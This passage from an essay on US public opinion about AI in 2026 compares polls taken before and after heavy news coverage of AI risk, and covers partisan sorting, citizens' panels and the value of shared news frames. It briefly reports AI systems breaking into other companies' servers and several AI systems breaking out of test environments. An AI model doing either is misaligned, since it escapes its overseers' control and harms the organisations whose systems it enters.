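Polls should help answer this question, because news coverage surged unusually in September 2026 and pollsters asked about AI throughout the year. Quinnipiac University asked one question twice, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) reports that in March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent expected more good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 53 and 34 percent at the end of September, after the coverage of Coxon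 and the president's reply.

One of the biggest AI stories ever made no visible difference to how people answered that question. But stories about extinction have little to do with daily life, so the coverage may have made people more afraid of catastrophe without changing their answer about their daily routine.

Quinnipiac also found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* had found 41 percent concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The 32-point difference doesn't show that news coverage raised concern, because the pollsters asked different questions and found their respondents in different ways. Quinnipiac asked about something future AI systems "could potentially" do, and a person can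 be somewhat concerned about that while thinking it very unlikely. YouGov asked about something that any technology *will* do. Between these two polls, in late May and early June, another poll asked voters a stricter question still. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

Publication dates can also mislead. On 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned, Pew published a survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Pew had done the interviews in June, before the public had heard of Coxon or the Hugging Face hack. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini 2026), published on 29 October, used the same June interviews. A reader who sorted polls by publication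 date would count both as evidence of the mood after September.

Opinion had also been moving for years. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, people who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one, compared with more than five to one in 2026. (Roser notes that the 2021 question had slightly different wording.) TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent two years earlier. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) had already described growing worry about work. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who feared that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27 percent. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job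 Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism beyond the United States, across a 37-country survey. Interviews on that scale must have begun more than nine days before Pew published the survey on 17 September.

Even polls that repeat a question word for word can't isolate the effect of news coverage. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66 percent in favour of more regulation in October, six points more than the previous December. Between those dates, AI systems broke into other companies' servers, communities fought over data centres, and millions more people tried AI products at work. Some people changed their minds because of these events, some because of how the news described them, and some because they had started using AI at work.

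A cleaner method would be possible if a pollster happened to be interviewing people throughout the second week of September. Researchers could then compare those who answered before the evening of the 8th with those who answered after it, because little else would have changed over so few days. It would be better still to interview the same people again and record what they had read in between.

### What the public did not take from the coverage

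People's answers in late September don't simply mirror the frames in the news. Three weeks into a story about loss of control, 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC carried out from 24 to 28 September. Of those polled, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. The president had answered the loss-of-control story with the race frame, but slightly fewer than half wanted high priority for competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing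 too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the news agency's own story on the poll.

That story also shows how a frame can get into the reporting of public opinion. It says the risk of AI escaping human control "has been emerging as a more pressing concern", which a single poll can't show. The first members of the public it quotes raise other concerns. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, is frustrated that the president won't regulate the companies. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, imagines self-driving trucks running up and down his interstate day and night.

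Being worried about AI also doesn't make it a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues, far fewer than thought extinction likely. The headline's "don't care" is unfair, because a voter may care a great deal and still think that no candidate can do anything about it, or that paying the rent is more urgent. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities by late October. Navigator Research did find that more people wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though behind inflation. So September's coverage may have moved AI up the public agenda, but not to the top.

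### Partisan sorting

Repetition could also divide the public if each party's supporters learn from their own side which danger to believe in. In 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' views barely changed.

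Opinion on AI risk has sorted by party, but the cause hasn't been established. News coverage doesn't explain it well, because right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones between 2022 and 2024, and conservatives' fear didn't grow. Politicians' positions may matter more. President Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September. The following weekend, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Without figures from the week before, nobody can tell how much of that gap was new.

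The parties are much closer on what to do. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found majorities for more regulation among both Democrats (74 percent) and Republicans (61 percent). In the AP-NORC poll, 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, even though a Republican president opposed slowing it down. Many people haven't tied the issue to a party. In July, 51 percent told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, and in September 39 percent told AP-NORC that neither could be trusted to handle it well. If reporters cover AI as a fight between the president and his critics, they may be teaching people to take sides before hearing the options. That would be bad for deliberation even if every fact in the coverage were right.

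### With time to think

Organisers of citizens' panels and deliberative polls try to find out what people would think if they had time to consider an issue, whereas an ordinary poll records their immediate answers. They choose participants at random from the population, give them briefing papers that supporters of different positions have checked, and let them question experts and argue in small groups over several days. A citizens' panel usually ends with joint recommendations. In a deliberative poll, participants answer the same questionnaire before and after, so the organisers can see which opinions changed.

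These methods could reveal what news coverage leaves out. A researcher could compare every problem and remedy that participants raised with those in the news from the same country and month. If panel members kept asking who pays when a system fails, and newspapers hardly mentioned it, coverage would have failed the test of remedies by the standard of its own readers. No such comparison seems to exist for AI news, so we don't know how far the repeated frames differ from considered opinion. Interviews like those with Stewart and Theusch can't replace it, because a reporter picked the quotations and neither person had spent a weekend discussing AI with people who disagreed.

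The comparison would be imperfect, because briefing papers contain frames too, and organisers who need an expert on AI may call the same few people as newspapers do. A panel that heard only from AI companies and their best-known critics could deliberate carefully and still propose the remedies already in the news. Recording which ideas came from the experts and which from the participants would be useful.

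### The case for shared frames

Some repetition helps public debate. People who want to act together need a common description of the problem. If everyone had a different explanation for a blackout, they couldn't jointly demand anything of the electricity company. Frames such as "the company knew" or "nobody could switch it off" let strangers understand one another quickly. Stories may also recur because similar events keep happening. When several AI systems broke out of test environments in one summer, a newspaper that looked for a new angle each time would have hidden the pattern.

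A shared word like "guardrails" can attract wide agreement without showing which policies people want. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. Few political questions get that much agreement, and a politician could use it to pass a law. But almost nobody could object to the word, and President Trump had used it to mean a strong and smart president. Quinnipiac got a more informative answer by asking about a specific remedy, and 86 percent agreed that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

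This supports the case for shared frames, because it suggests that people can go from a slogan to a policy when someone offers them one. But they can only choose from the policies they are offered. Much of the argument in September was about speed. When Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop, slow down or carry on, 47 percent wanted them to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That scale doesn't cover liability for accidents or a right to appeal against an automated decision. The charge that AI coverage leaves out remedies is therefore more serious than the charge that it leaves out problems. People plausibly don't ask for remedies they never hear about. Pollsters could easily test this by describing one to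 half their respondents, then asking all of them an open question about what the government should do.

Repetition might also make people pay less attention to a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, especially if nothing has visibly changed since they last heard it. Fatigue could explain the gap in Jain's poll between how much people fear AI and how high a priority they give it, but so could feeling powerless or having more urgent bills. The attention Coxon got after years of similar warnings also suggests that not everyone had tuned out. Fatigue with AI warnings is untested. To test for it, researchers would have to follow the same readers for a year or more and see whether those who had read the most warnings became the least likely to open the next one.
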